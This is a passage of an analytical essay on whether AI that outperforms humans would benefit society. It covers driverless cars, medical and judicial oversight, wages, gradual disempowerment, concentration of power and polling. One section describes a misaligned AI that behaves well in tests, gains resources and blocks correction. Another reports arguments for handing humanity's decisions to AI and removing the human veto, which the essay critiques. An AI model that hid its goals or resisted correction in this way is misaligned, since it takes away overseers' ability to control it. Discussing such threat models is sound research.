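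The choice of comparison group matters because the human average includes people who are drunk, tired or driving an old car. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) cites critics who think the gap between Waymo and human drivers mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. The insurance figures are evidence against that, since the gap is almost as large when the human drivers have the newest cars. It is harder to say whether Waymo also beats a sober, attentive driver. Waymo says it compares itself with all local drivers to measure its effect on current road safety, and that attentive drivers' crash rate can't be calculated because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

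The IIHS result rests on only 64 driverless crashes, and it varies by city. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The findings also do not extend to other companies. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that Waymo is the only major operator that publishes its driverless mileage.

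Even if the cars drove perfectly, they would still be in crashes, because other people would drive into them. Front-to-rear collisions already account for 88 of the roughly 180 injury crashes in Waymo's figures. In the IIHS study, *Rise of the machines*, Waymo's rate of hitting another vehicle from behind was 91% lower than human drivers' rate, but its rate of being hit from behind was only 40% lower. As the cars improve, human drivers will probably cause a growing share of the remaining crashes.

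In that situation, people who chose to drive themselves would expose pedestrians to a danger that taking a driverless taxi would avoid. Drivers already have to justify the risk they impose, through licences, eyesight tests and limits on alcohol. Many would have a good reason to drive. Driverless taxis do not serve most of the country, and a family on a farm may never have one within reach. Enjoyment of driving is a weaker reason, because other people bear much of the risk.

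Even so, the average includes drunk drivers, so it overstates the danger that a careful, sober driver poses. The data that would show by how much are missing. If perfect self-driving cars were cheap and plentiful in a city, people who wanted to drive there would have to justify it, but present evidence doesn't support a ban.

According to Infobae, officials in some large American cities resist Waymo because of traffic disruption and the possible loss of driving jobs. If the cars stopped blocking streets, the traffic objection would no longer apply, but the objection about jobs would get stronger, even more so if machines also took over most other occupations.

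### What a doctor's oversight is for

The randomised trial *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo, Hom and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a doctor with AI does better than either alone, as doctors and patients have often assumed. Fifty American doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Some could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources, and the others had only the usual sources. The median score was 76% for doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

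The doctors with GPT-4 did no worse than their colleagues, but they did worse than GPT-4 did alone. One reason for caution is that the researchers wrote the instructions for GPT-4 when it worked alone, while the doctors had no training in how to use it. The cases also came in writing, so a person had already examined the patient and decided what to record. The scores measured the quality of reasoning on a few cases, not the share of patients diagnosed correctly. GPT-4 is also a 2023 model, and newer systems and better training might widen or narrow the gap.

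But the result makes it easy to imagine a system that diagnoses better than any doctor, and doctors who are wrong more often than right when they overrule it. Requiring a doctor to approve every diagnosis would then harm some patients. If the requirement exists to catch errors, it would defeat its purpose, and a hospital should drop it or keep it only for the kinds of cases where trials show that doctors help.

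Oversight may have purposes besides catching errors. A man with early prostate cancer has to choose between an operation that may leave him incontinent and years of monitoring a tumour that may never harm him. A perfect diagnostic system could give him the odds of each outcome, but it could not settle how much he should mind each one, and he may want to discuss that with someone who will take his answer seriously. He may also want to know whether the hospital set the system to recommend whatever costs least.

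These purposes would still matter if the system worked, but they require a doctor at a different point. The man needs help choosing a treatment, and someone at the hospital needs the power to change the system's goal. Having a doctor sign the diagnosis provides neither. Lawmakers who require human oversight therefore have to decide what it should achieve, because checking for errors and advising patients are different jobs.

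### The right to a human judge

Courts decide what happened and then what to do about it. Accuracy matters a great deal in the first decision. If a machine never convicted an innocent person, anyone who still insisted on human judges would have to justify that choice to the people those judges wrongly imprisoned.

In sentencing, by contrast, an objection would remain even if predictions were perfect. In *State v. Loomis*, Eric Loomis challenged his prison sentence in Wisconsin because the judge had consulted a score from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending by a method its maker kept secret. In 2016, the state's Supreme Court upheld the sentence but ruled that such a score may not determine a sentence. Loomis complained partly that the secrecy prevented him from checking whether the score was accurate. That complaint would no longer apply if everyone knew the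 score was perfect, but he could still ask why a person should spend longer in prison for crimes he has not committed yet.

Yao (2026), in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, separates safety from legitimacy on similar grounds. A public agency could classify every benefits claim correctly and still give claimants no meaningful way to challenge the rule it used. Yao argues that explanations and appeals would be necessary even if systems made no errors, because they help show who has authority over a decision and keep it open to revision.

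The legal scholar Aziz Huq is more sceptical. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), he found little support for a general right to a human decision and proposed a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead. Human judges can be opaque too, and the reasons they give may not be the real reasons for their decisions.

Huq's argument is strong against the idea that a human must make every decision. Accountability requires someone to explain the decision, someone with the power to change it, and a public that can remove people who use that power badly. None of this requires a human to make the initial decision. A driver loses nothing important if a machine issues a parking fine and a competent official hears the appeal.

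So a right to a human decision rests more on accountability than on accuracy, but accountability supports a somewhat different right: access to a person with the authority and knowledge to overrule the machine. For a long prison sentence, some people will want more, because they may feel that only someone who could imagine losing his own freedom should take away theirs. This objection resembles Asaro's argument about killing, and for the same reason it would remain even if the system worked. But it is hard to see why a defendant who disagrees should have to accept a human judge, and one who expected prejudice from that judge might well prefer the machine.

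### Losing the ability to contest

An appeal to a person does little good if that person can no longer judge the case. Using AI may quickly weaken the skill needed to do so. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths that can become cancer. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between the patients or heavier workloads may explain part of the fall.

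Losing a skill to AI would mostly stop mattering if the AI always worked and was always available, because nobody would need to do the task unaided, just as few people now need to navigate by the stars. Deskilling in this ordinary sense is a concern because power cuts and software faults can leave people without a working AI.

Yao has something else in mind. He defines "perfect AI" as AI that executes tasks flawlessly once people have given it goals, constraints and a role. It makes no errors of fact, safety, privacy or bias, but it has no rightful authority to decide which purposes should govern or whose interests count. He then asks what people would still need to learn, and his answer is five capacities:

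- setting and revising goals
- giving reasons for a result
- contesting it
- refusing or rebuilding a system that has become harmful
- taking part in the shared practices through which people learn to judge

He calls the loss of these capacities "capacity dissolution". It can happen even when experts keep their technical skill and people keep a formal right of appeal. For example, a welfare office might automate its decisions because its staff are overwhelmed. The decisions become faster and more consistent, so the office gives its caseworkers fewer difficult cases, and new caseworkers never learn how the rules fit unusual lives. Ten years later, an applicant asks why the rules count a grant for her disabled son as income, and nobody she can reach knows enough to say whether they should. The system has applied the rule perfectly, but the rule is bad, and each successful delegation has left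 caseworkers with fewer chances to learn to recognize such problems.

Yao accepts that a society can leave most technical knowledge to specialists, and he warns against preserving needless paperwork in the name of learning. But he wants enough people in enough places to be able to explain, challenge and change a decision. That might mean deliberately giving new doctors and caseworkers difficult cases, and giving experienced ones time to review borderline results.

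His argument is conceptual, and he doesn't measure how fast these capacities fade. The Polish study doesn't provide that evidence, because finding adenomas is a technical skill, unlike contesting a rule.

Yao stipulates that perfect AI has no authority over goals, so people still need to set them by definition. A critic could object that some broadly superhuman AI might also be better than people at choosing goals. Yao replies that such a system would be making moral and political judgments, not merely executing tasks. That is true, but it doesn't show that people should reserve those judgments for themselves.

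The better reply is that being good at choosing goals does not give anyone the right to choose them for others. A town that elects a mediocre council still has a right to run its own affairs, even if a retired judge nearby would govern it better. Anyone who accepts this has a reason to preserve the capacities Yao lists, however good machines become. Someone who thinks only results matter has much less reason to preserve them, apart from the chance that the machines are worse than they seem.

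### Where the test gives the wrong answer

Whether an objection would remain if a system worked perfectly depends on what the system's task is. The hospital software that Obermeyer and colleagues examined used a patient's cost as a stand-in for sickness. If its task was to predict cost, a perfect version would still have passed over many sick Black patients, so the objection would remain. The same unfairness was a defect if the task was to find the sickest patients, and a perfect version would not have it. Anyone who uses this test therefore has to state the task first and say who chose it. A company that defines the task itself can make most objections look like either bugs or political disagreements.

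For some tasks, perfect performance is not even possible. Sharma (2024), in *To Be, Or Not To Be?*, uses the term "Impossible AI" for systems whose task nobody could ever validly perform. One of his examples is software that infers criminality from a face. Criminality is not a trait that a face could reveal, so supposing that such software works perfectly is like supposing that a horoscope does. The supposition also does harm. Sharma warns against "criti-hype", criticism that accepts the seller's claims about what a product can do, and a debate over whether perfect criminality detectors would invade privacy gives the seller exactly that. The objection that they don't work is defect-dependent in form, but it will never lapse. (Which systems belong on the list is contested, and Sharma accepts the usual examples only provisionally.)

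The test also doesn't account for time. Calling an objection defect-dependent means that fixing the defect would end it, not that the defect will be fixed soon or at all. Waymo's record in 2026 doesn't help someone hit by a worse driverless car in 2023, and a tenant rejected by faulty screening software needs housing before the software is fixed. A developer who expects to fix a fault next year has a reason to delay the release, but no excuse for the harm the fault causes in the meantime.

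## Whether AI that outperforms people would be good for society

Judging whether broadly superhuman AI would make society better off requires a standard, and people already disagree about equality, progress and what makes a life good. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) try to get round this disagreement. They ask, for example, whether superintelligence would give people reason to care about economic equality more, or differently, than they do now, whatever their current views, without saying how much anyone should care about it. They call this a "vector field" approach, because a vector field assigns a direction to every point. The resulting desiderata, or desirable features, fall under four headings.

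Efficiency covers the total size of the benefits and the avoidance of waste and disaster. If two developers race, each may skip safety tests that both would have preferred to run. Both then face a greater risk than if they had agreed to slow down.

Allocation is about who gets the benefits. A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would share the risk that superintelligence goes wrong, so fairness requires that she also share in the gains if it goes well.

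Advanced AI could add digital minds to the population. These minds may deserve moral consideration, and they could suffer inside a processor without anyone noticing. They could also copy themselves, and if each copy had a vote, a rich candidate could win an election by paying for copies of supporters. A democracy would then have to deny some persons an equal vote, restrict the creation of new ones, or let money buy elections.

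Process is about how people make the decisions. Consent usually makes a deal acceptable, but it would mean little if one side had a "super-persuader", a system that could talk almost anyone into almost anything. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a person's consent might then count only if she had a capable AI adviser of her own.

Bostrom and colleagues assume that superintelligence may arrive and ask how to govern it, and their list of things to want includes its eventual safe development. Anyone using the list to decide whether superintelligence is desirable has to remove that item, because keeping it presupposes that the answer is yes. The list also doesn't weight its items, so it can't be used to determine whether a richer but less equal world is an improvement.

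### Medicine, abundance and relief from bad jobs

The most detailed argument that such AI would be good for society concerns medicine. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei predicts that powerful AI would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years. He defines powerful AI as, among other things, a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, and he repeats this definition in *The Adolescence of Technology*. Amodei runs Anthropic, which sells AI, so he has a commercial interest in the prediction, but he explains his reasoning in enough detail for others to check it.

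Amodei estimates that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology. Many of these discoveries are tools, such as CRISPR gene editing, that let biologists measure or change living things precisely. He thinks they could come at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers. The same few people tend to make them, which suggests that they depend on skill rather than luck, and many could have been made years earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. AI would supply the missing talent by acting as a virtual biologist, designing experiments and directing robots or people to run them.

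This evidence is suggestive at best. A scientist with one famous discovery also gets more funding and better students, which help her make the next. An idea that looks obvious in hindsight may have been hard to pick out from thousands of others.

Amodei doubts that anyone could get a century of progress in a single year, because cells take days to grow, animal experiments take months, and some discoveries have to wait for others. He is less worried about clinical trials, which he thinks are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. Statistics supports this view, since a trial needs roughly a hundred times as many patients to detect an effect a tenth as large. The mRNA vaccines for COVID worked very well, and regulators approved them in nine months. His forecast therefore depends on AI finding treatments with large effects, and how much society benefits depends on whether people can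 get them.

The medical argument for broadly superhuman AI also depends on how much more it would cure than narrower systems would. Amodei's proof of principle is AlphaFold, a narrow system that predicts the shapes of proteins. If a collection of narrow tools could deliver most of the medical benefit, that benefit would be no reason to want AI that also outperforms people at teaching, governing and keeping people company. Even a complete virtual biologist would not need those abilities. Amodei could answer, perhaps rightly, that great discoveries come from connecting distant pieces of knowledge, which takes general intelligence.

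Abundance comes from replacing labour, because a company can copy an AI worker for the cost of the computers, while a skilled human worker takes decades to raise and train. Bostrom and colleagues imagine an economy so large that 5% of its output would give everyone on Earth $40,000 a year. World output would have to reach about $6 quadrillion, or 50 to 75 times its 2017 level, which takes about six doublings. Output per person has doubled roughly every 35 years over the past century, and at that rate six doublings would take about two centuries. The economist Robin Hanson, whom they cite, thinks the economy could double every year or even every month once machines reach human-level intelligence.

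Smaller gains would require much more generosity. Russell estimates that general-purpose AI could raise world output to $750 trillion a year, but 5% of that is less than $5,000 each for the 7.6 billion people alive in 2018. Paying everyone $40,000 would take about 40% of it, and taxpayers would fight over that as they fight over taxes now. In the richer world, Bostrom and colleagues argue, it hardly matters whether the owners of the wealth give away 1% or 10%, as long as they give something. Nothing about the technology guarantees that they will meet even this modest condition.

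AI could also take over work that injures or exhausts people. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), the philosopher John Danaher argues that paid work is bad for many people and getting worse, and that they should welcome its end. But most people who do dangerous work do it for the money, so a miner replaced by machines may be worse off, even though he is safer, if he has no other income.

Companies also won't necessarily automate the worst jobs first. Many of these jobs pay badly and require physical work, so replacing the workers with robots may save little money. Well-paid desk work needs only software, so AI could replace a city's radiologists long before its sewer workers.

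### Losing control of the system

All these benefits assume that the system does what people want. Russell doubted this because nobody can write down everything people care about. Developers instead train systems on examples and rewards, and can check the results only in situations they think to test. A system that has picked up the wrong goal may behave well in tests because good behaviour serves that goal for now. Since it works, people give it access to more computers, money and laboratories. By the time the wrong goal shows, the system may be able to prevent anyone from correcting it. Bostrom and colleagues consider it plausible that the risk of destruction, including human extinction, would not be very small.

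Competition makes this more likely, because a developer who stops to test may lose to one who doesn't. Careless companies may still be good at building AI. *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, gives two examples from other industries. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015. Boeing's managers knew about flaws in the flight control system of the 737 MAX and played them down, and two crashes killed 346 people. Both companies are still giants in highly competitive industries. Two cases can't show how often cutting corners helps a company, but they do show that the market doesn't reliably remove companies that do it.

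The computer scientist Cal Newport calls superintelligence a fairy tale and blames the harm on the people chasing it. He considers OpenAI's handling of a hacking test negligent, comparing it to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway in the hope that one will avoid crashing long enough to win a contest. He may well be right about the negligence, but the argument about misalignment applies to any system that can do great damage while pursuing the wrong goal, even if it is not superintelligent. Negligent developers make such a system more likely.

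A better reply is that this objection depends on the AI having defects, so it counts against building such AI too early, not against ever building it. Even Yudkowsky and Soares accept this. But engineers usually learn about defects by investigating accidents, and an accident with such AI might leave nobody to investigate. Bostrom and colleagues therefore want safety techniques to exist before they are needed, and to work without much cost, delay or loss of performance. If the safe version were slower or more expensive, firms that skipped the precautions would have an advantage.

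### Wages when machines do everything better

Even if the system does exactly what its owner wants, most people live on wages, and the owner may have little reason to hire them. Daniel Susskind thinks some paid work would remain if machines were more productive than people at every economically useful task.

One of his reasons is comparative advantage. If the footballer Lionel Messi were also the world's fastest knitter, he should still leave the knitting to others, because every hour he spent on it would be an hour away from football. Similarly, machines that are better at everything should concentrate on the tasks where their lead is greatest and leave the rest to people.

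That gives people something to do, but it may not give them a living. Say a machine can write 100 reports or give 20 haircuts in an hour, while a person can write one report or give one haircut. The person should cut hair, where the machine is only 20 times better. But if customers care only about the haircut, they won't pay a person more than they would pay for the machine's. If a machine costs *c* dollars an hour to rent, and a person and a machine complete *h* and *m* units of a task in an hour, the most the person can earn at that task is

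$$w = c \times \frac{h}{m}$$

If a machine rents for $20 an hour, the barber can earn at most $1 an hour. If the rent falls to $1, he can earn at most five cents. The limit on wages is high while machines are scarce and expensive to rent, but it falls as companies build more of them.

Economists have not settled how AI that outperforms people would affect society. In some of Susskind's models, wages fall to zero as people crowd into a shrinking set of tasks. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo found a more hopeful outcome, but it depends heavily on the economy continuing to create tasks in which people have the comparative advantage.

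The limit on wages does not apply where customers want a person. Some will pay extra for a hand-tailored suit. A dying person may want company that shares her feelings as well as recognising them. A society may also insist, on moral grounds, that a human judge sentences criminals. Susskind thinks these preferences and principles could weaken. Few people would keep choosing a human doctor no matter how much better machines became, and moral objections that depend partly on results lose force as the results improve. Customers would also need money to pay for human work, and most now get it from wages.

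A more promising reply is that people need an income, but not necessarily a wage. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a path from widespread use of AI, through the loss of viable jobs, to people who cannot afford to survive. It concludes that much of the protection would have to come from managing AI's integration into society and making sure that people's needs are met. A sufficiently rich economy could easily afford this. Whether the end of wages would be a catastrophe or close to what Danaher hopes for could therefore depend on the rules on ownership and tax. In either case, most people would depend on payments that somebody else could stop.

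### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) centres on this dependence. It argues that people could permanently lose their influence over society even if no AI system seized power or made a sudden leap in ability.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and states now serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on people to work, think and pay taxes, so they cannot neglect people for long. The economy is mostly people making things for other people. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to labour. People can easily overlook how much this dependence protects them, because nobody has ever lived without it.

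AI could remove this protection step by step:

1. Firms that let AI make decisions outcompete firms that insist on close human oversight.
2. As AI replaces workers, a smaller share of income goes to people, and what they want to buy has less influence on what the economy produces.
3. States come to depend on taxes from AI profits rather than from citizens' work, and have less reason to represent them.
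4. Companies that profit from the change use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it harder to reverse.

People may also stop learning skills they expect machines to take over, so fewer of them could take the work back. This is similar to Yao's fear about caseworkers, but across a whole economy.

People could become disempowered without anyone intending it, and it might not look like a disaster at first. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay rich while their share of economic decisions shrinks. Economic growth is strong, but more and more of the output goes to purposes no human chose. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people can no longer afford even necessities.

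Countries that depend on oil revenue offer one comparison. A government that doesn't need to tax its citizens can more easily ignore them, and many such governments do. Norway, however, was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has stayed one. This suggests that strong institutions can survive if they are in place before the oil money arrives. The comparison is imperfect because Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its hospitals and police its streets.

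Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that society in this story slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes things worse but leave out feedback that would slow the process, such as political movements and changes in public attitudes. People also act on what they expect. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. In the same way, a widespread belief that AI will soon take over could cause upheaval, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity", before any system is able to take over.

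Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and resist. They answer that people might try to use the state to protect their economic power, while companies used theirs to win over the state. Jedlička gives good reason to doubt that the slide would be smooth, but a conflict may end badly too. AI would also remove much of the public's leverage, since a strike works only if the employer needs the strikers. Opposition would be strongest early on, when the harm was still small and hard to prove, so the timing of any protections is very important.

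### Who ends up with the power

Ordinary people could lose power to AI systems, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, or to the few people who own those systems. Bostrom and colleagues describe several ways power could become concentrated in a few people. Wages are more evenly spread than income from capital, so AI that replaces labour would tend to increase inequality. The first developer of superintelligence might gain a lead that nobody else could challenge. Automated police and surveillance could keep a regime in power without the support of the public or even its own elite, because obedient machines would carry out orders that human police might refuse, such as firing on a crowd.

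They do not claim that any of this is likely, only that extreme concentration is more likely with such AI than without it.

Their best answer to the danger is an agreement to share the gains from superintelligence and protect individual rights, made before anyone knows who will build it. Nearly everyone has reason to agree, because the deal works as insurance. They think most people would rather be certain of controlling their own lives than have a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90% chance of controlling nobody's, not even their own. Wealth works similarly, because a second fortune adds less to a life than the first.

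But like insurance, an agreement to share the gains has to be made before the outcome is known. Bostrom and colleagues finished this version of their paper in 2018, and it has since become easier to guess who might win. Jedlička describes leading AI research as controlled by seven American technology giants and a handful of other corporations. A company that expects to win has less reason to promise everyone else a share, and a country with no such company has little to offer in return.

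Some protections against disaster could also make the concentration of power worse. Bostrom and colleagues say that if AI made it easy to invent a weapon that could destroy humanity, preventing its use might require worldwide surveillance or a single authority with the power to suppress dangerous research. People who fear extinction might welcome an authority that people who fear tyranny would have good reason to oppose. Better alignment does not resolve this conflict if it only makes AI systems obey their owners faithfully, because a tyrant would want that too.

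### Achievement and purpose

A society could avoid all of this and still leave its members with little that needed doing. In a 2021 article, Danaher and the philosopher Sven Nyholm describe an "achievement gap". To achieve something, a person must bring about something valuable through their own effort and ability. If a machine does the difficult part, the person who gave the instruction has the result but can take little credit for it.

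In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom distinguishes shallow redundancy, in which people are no longer needed for paid work, from deep redundancy, in which much of their free time also loses its point. For example, someone who has stopped working might take up exercise, but a drug could keep her just as fit. She might devote herself to her children, but a machine might be better at parts of raising them.

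Both writers think people could respond by inventing purposes. Danaher favours a life built largely around games, broadly understood, in which people set themselves challenges and enjoy mastering them. Bostrom adds purposes that depend on traditions or on other people's wishes, as when a grandmother wants her grandson, and nobody else, to bake her birthday cake. The continued popularity of chess suggests this can work.

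Chess, however, never mattered for what it produced, whereas a researcher who has spent 20 years on a malaria vaccine wants the vaccine. If AI makes it in a week, she loses the chance to develop it herself, and no tournament can replace that. But it would be wrong for her to ask anyone to withhold the vaccine for her sake, because children would die while she finished her work.

The loss of achievement is therefore a weak reason to keep AI out of medicine, because it would be hard to justify giving up the cures to preserve human achievement. It is a stronger reason to keep AI from taking over songwriting, where nobody is harmed if a person takes a month to write a song.

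### Whose good counts

Even people who agree on the facts so far could want different things. An 80-year-old woman with cancer has reason to want powerful AI quickly, because it might come in time to cure her, while her grandson has time to wait for a safer version. The disagreement becomes far wider if AI systems can have lives that go well or badly, or if their intelligence is valuable in its own right.

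Some prominent figures in technology would accept AI as humanity's successor. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) reports that Google co-founder Larry Page considers superintelligent AI "just the next step in evolution" and has reportedly called efforts to prevent AI from causing human extinction "speciesist". Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has said that "we should not resist succession". David Krueger, one of Kulveit's co-authors, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that some people in the industry want AI to replace humanity, according to openparliament.ca.

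Hendrycks (2026), in *Suicidal Compassion*, thinks that a kinder-sounding view is more dangerous. The utilitarians he criticises count everyone's wellbeing equally and want the largest possible total. If computers could support immense numbers of blissful digital minds, the largest total might leave little or no room for humans. Hendrycks accepts that the utilitarians at AI companies may not want humanity to die out, but he fears that some of them would risk extinction if they had to choose between guaranteeing human survival and preserving the chance of that total.

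Hendrycks cites estimates by the researcher Andrew Critch that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because AI would be morally superior, and about 5% because it would be fitter to survive. Hendrycks mentions no survey that supports these estimates.

One of the arguments Hendrycks attacks comes from *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026), which the research organisation Forethought published as a personal guest post rather than as its own position. Bentham's Bulldog is a pseudonym, and Hendrycks names the writer as the philosopher Matthew Adelstein.

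Bentham's Bulldog argues that people should eventually let AI make most high-stakes decisions. He says developers can in principle make AI systems more virtuous than evolution made people, and that the systems will also be cleverer and fast enough to cope with a quickly changing world. Past societies approved of slavery, torture and wars of conquest, and he thinks it would be suspicious if ours were the first to make no terrible moral mistakes. He says merely asking AI for advice won't be enough, because people tend to ignore moral advice that they find strange or inconvenient. He compares leaving people with a veto to letting a beginner overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen.

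Before people hand over most decisions, he wants strong evidence that the systems have no hidden aims and have done well with smaller responsibilities, such as running a company. They should also be excellent at philosophy and willing to revise their values. If the handover comes early, he wants a legal process for people to take back control. He also suggests a compromise in which humans keep the solar system and AI decides what happens in the rest of the universe.

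In his comparison with chess, Bentham's Bulldog assumes what he needs to prove. A beginner can see that Carlsen is better because chess players agree on what counts as winning, but moral philosophers have no such agreement. He proposes asking professional philosophers whether AI has surpassed the best of them, but they disagree about the questions the AI would have to answer. He also compares handing over control to electing representatives, but voters can remove representatives. A right to take back control from AI, granted at the outset, would be worth little if the systems had since become much more powerful than the people exercising it.

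His conclusion depends more on the numbers than on either comparison. Citing Bostrom, he says that there could be a quadrillion digital minds for every human being, although he warns against taking the figure too literally. Even if the chance that such minds could be conscious is only one in a million, the expected number of conscious digital minds is still a billion for each human. If each one counts as much as a person, their interests will outweigh any effects on human wages, power and purpose. If they don't count, or if people may give priority to their own kind, most of his case fails. The verdict therefore depends largely on how much weight digital minds get relative to humans, rather than on what AI would do to human society.

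It also changes what counts as a problem. One of his preferred routes to the handover is to give AI systems political rights and let them gain power as their numbers grow. Bostrom and colleagues list almost the same development, in which copied minds outvote the original humans, as a danger to democracy.

Hendrycks answers with Eigenism, the view that people should care about others' wellbeing in proportion to how closely they are connected. This matches how parents feel about their children, and it gives humans a reason not to let AI replace them. But engineers in California have almost no connection to the girl in Azerbaijan, so Eigenism seems to give them little reason to care about the risk they impose on her. Equal concern for everyone's wellbeing, which Hendrycks considers dangerous, would protect her much better.

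He may also overstate how readily utilitarians would gamble. A misaligned system might produce no happy minds at all, and extinction would rule out a second attempt, so even someone who cares only about total happiness has strong reasons to be careful. As a remedy, he suggests that once AI can do most AI research, the US government could block the influence of utilitarians within AI companies on the public's behalf. But that would give whoever was in office great influence over the values of the most powerful machines in the world, and a public that feared concentrated power might not see this as protection.

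Still, Hendrycks is right that a few employees should not decide for everyone else whose good counts. Bentham's Bulldog could agree, since he wants safeguards against any company or government building AI to serve its own narrow interests. The two disagree about whether humans should keep the final say after making that choice.

### The same machine under different rules

An AI system that outperforms people in most activities and reliably does what its operators ask could affect two countries very differently. In one, a single company owns the system, pays little tax and replaces most of the workforce within three years. The courts and schools cannot keep up, and people who have lost their wages have no bargaining power left. In the other, the public owns a large share of the same system and every citizen receives a dividend from it. Parliament has 20 years to decide which choices should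 stay with people, and an independent body can shut the system down.

The second country could still go wrong, but someone could consistently want the system there and oppose it in the first country, even though its abilities are identical in both. Whether a system is desirable also depends on who owns it, what rules they follow and how quickly it arrives. A yes or no answer about broadly superhuman AI is therefore incomplete without these details.

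Some people can judge AI that outperforms humans without considering how a society would build and govern it. Anyone convinced that developers will never be able to control such AI can reject it under every arrangement, and someone who gives digital minds full moral weight might accept almost any arrangement in which those minds flourish. Everyone else has to judge particular arrangements, and only those that a society has some chance of getting, since it can't simply combine one country's AI with another's laws. For example, people can oppose the leading companies building such AI at their present speed and under present laws, but still want the technology eventually.

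## Who decides whether such systems are wanted

People who agree about what superhuman AI would do may still disagree on whether to have it under the proposed arrangements. Someone then has to turn millions of different judgments into one decision. When people say that "society" finds a technology desirable, they may mean that most people want it, that most people would want it if they were well informed, or that a legitimate procedure, such as a vote in parliament, has approved it.

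### Popular support, informed support and legitimate approval

American drivers in the 1920s liked leaded petrol because it stopped their engines from knocking. In 1926, a committee appointed by the US Surgeon General found no good grounds for banning it. But few parents would have wanted leaded petrol if they had known how badly lead harms children's brains.

By contrast, most Americans opposed seat-belt laws when states began to pass them in the 1980s, although many would probably have changed their minds if they had known the accident figures better.

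Sometimes a project benefits people and lacks only their approval. Suppose a company ends malaria in a district by releasing modified mosquitoes without asking anyone. The residents may be delighted, even after learning every detail, but the company had no right to take that risk on their behalf. Likewise, a company that secretly built a benevolent superintelligence would have had no right to take that risk on behalf of everyone on Earth.

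Polls measure popular support. They give only hints about informed support, and they can't stand in for approval.

### What Americans tell pollsters

The most direct evidence from 2025 is *Opinions on Advanced AI Development*, an online survey of 2,000 American adults by the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, published it. Respondents first read a description of superhuman AI as systems that far outperform the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. This description is closer to superintelligence than to broadly superhuman AI.

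The survey classed 64% of respondents as "not bought in" to developing such systems. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* splits that figure into 30% who think nobody should ever develop them and 34% who would allow it only after confirmation that people can control them and make them safe. Another 16% were "bought in" and would let development proceed through normal business processes or as fast as possible. The article discloses that FLI gives money to Transformer's publisher.

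The same firm surveyed 1,000 registered voters in late September 2026. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% opposed companies building superintelligent AI, which the survey defined as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything. Some 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. The firm put a different question to a different group this time, so the lower figure doesn't show that opposition has fallen.

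Most other polls ask about AI in general. The table includes results from Fox News (*Voters say go slow on AI development*), Pew Research Center (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026), Quinnipiac University (2026), AP-NORC (in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026) and ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos (in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*).

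| Poll | Respondents | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025 | 2,000 US adults | How should developers proceed with superhuman AI? | 30% never; 34% only once confirmed safe and controllable; 16% through normal business or as fast as possible |
| Bryson Gillette, September 2026, in Mousicos | 1,000 registered US voters | Support or oppose companies building superintelligent AI? | 58% oppose |
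| Fox News, December 2025 | 1,001 registered US voters | A careful approach to manage risks, or rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China? | 8 in 10 careful; 2 in 10 rapid |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | US adults | How fast is AI advancing? | 63% too quickly; 19% about right; 2% too slowly; 16% not sure |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, March 2026 | US adults | "Do you think the government is doing enough to regulate the use of AI"? | 13% yes; 74% no |
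| AP-NORC, in the Los Angeles Times, October 2026 | US adults | How fast is AI developing? | 64% too fast; 27% about right; 8% too slow |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, in The Pulse of NH, October 2026 | US adults | Is AI good or bad for society? | 57% bad; 42% good |

All of these respondents live in the United States, which has about 4% of the world's population.

### How the question changes the answer

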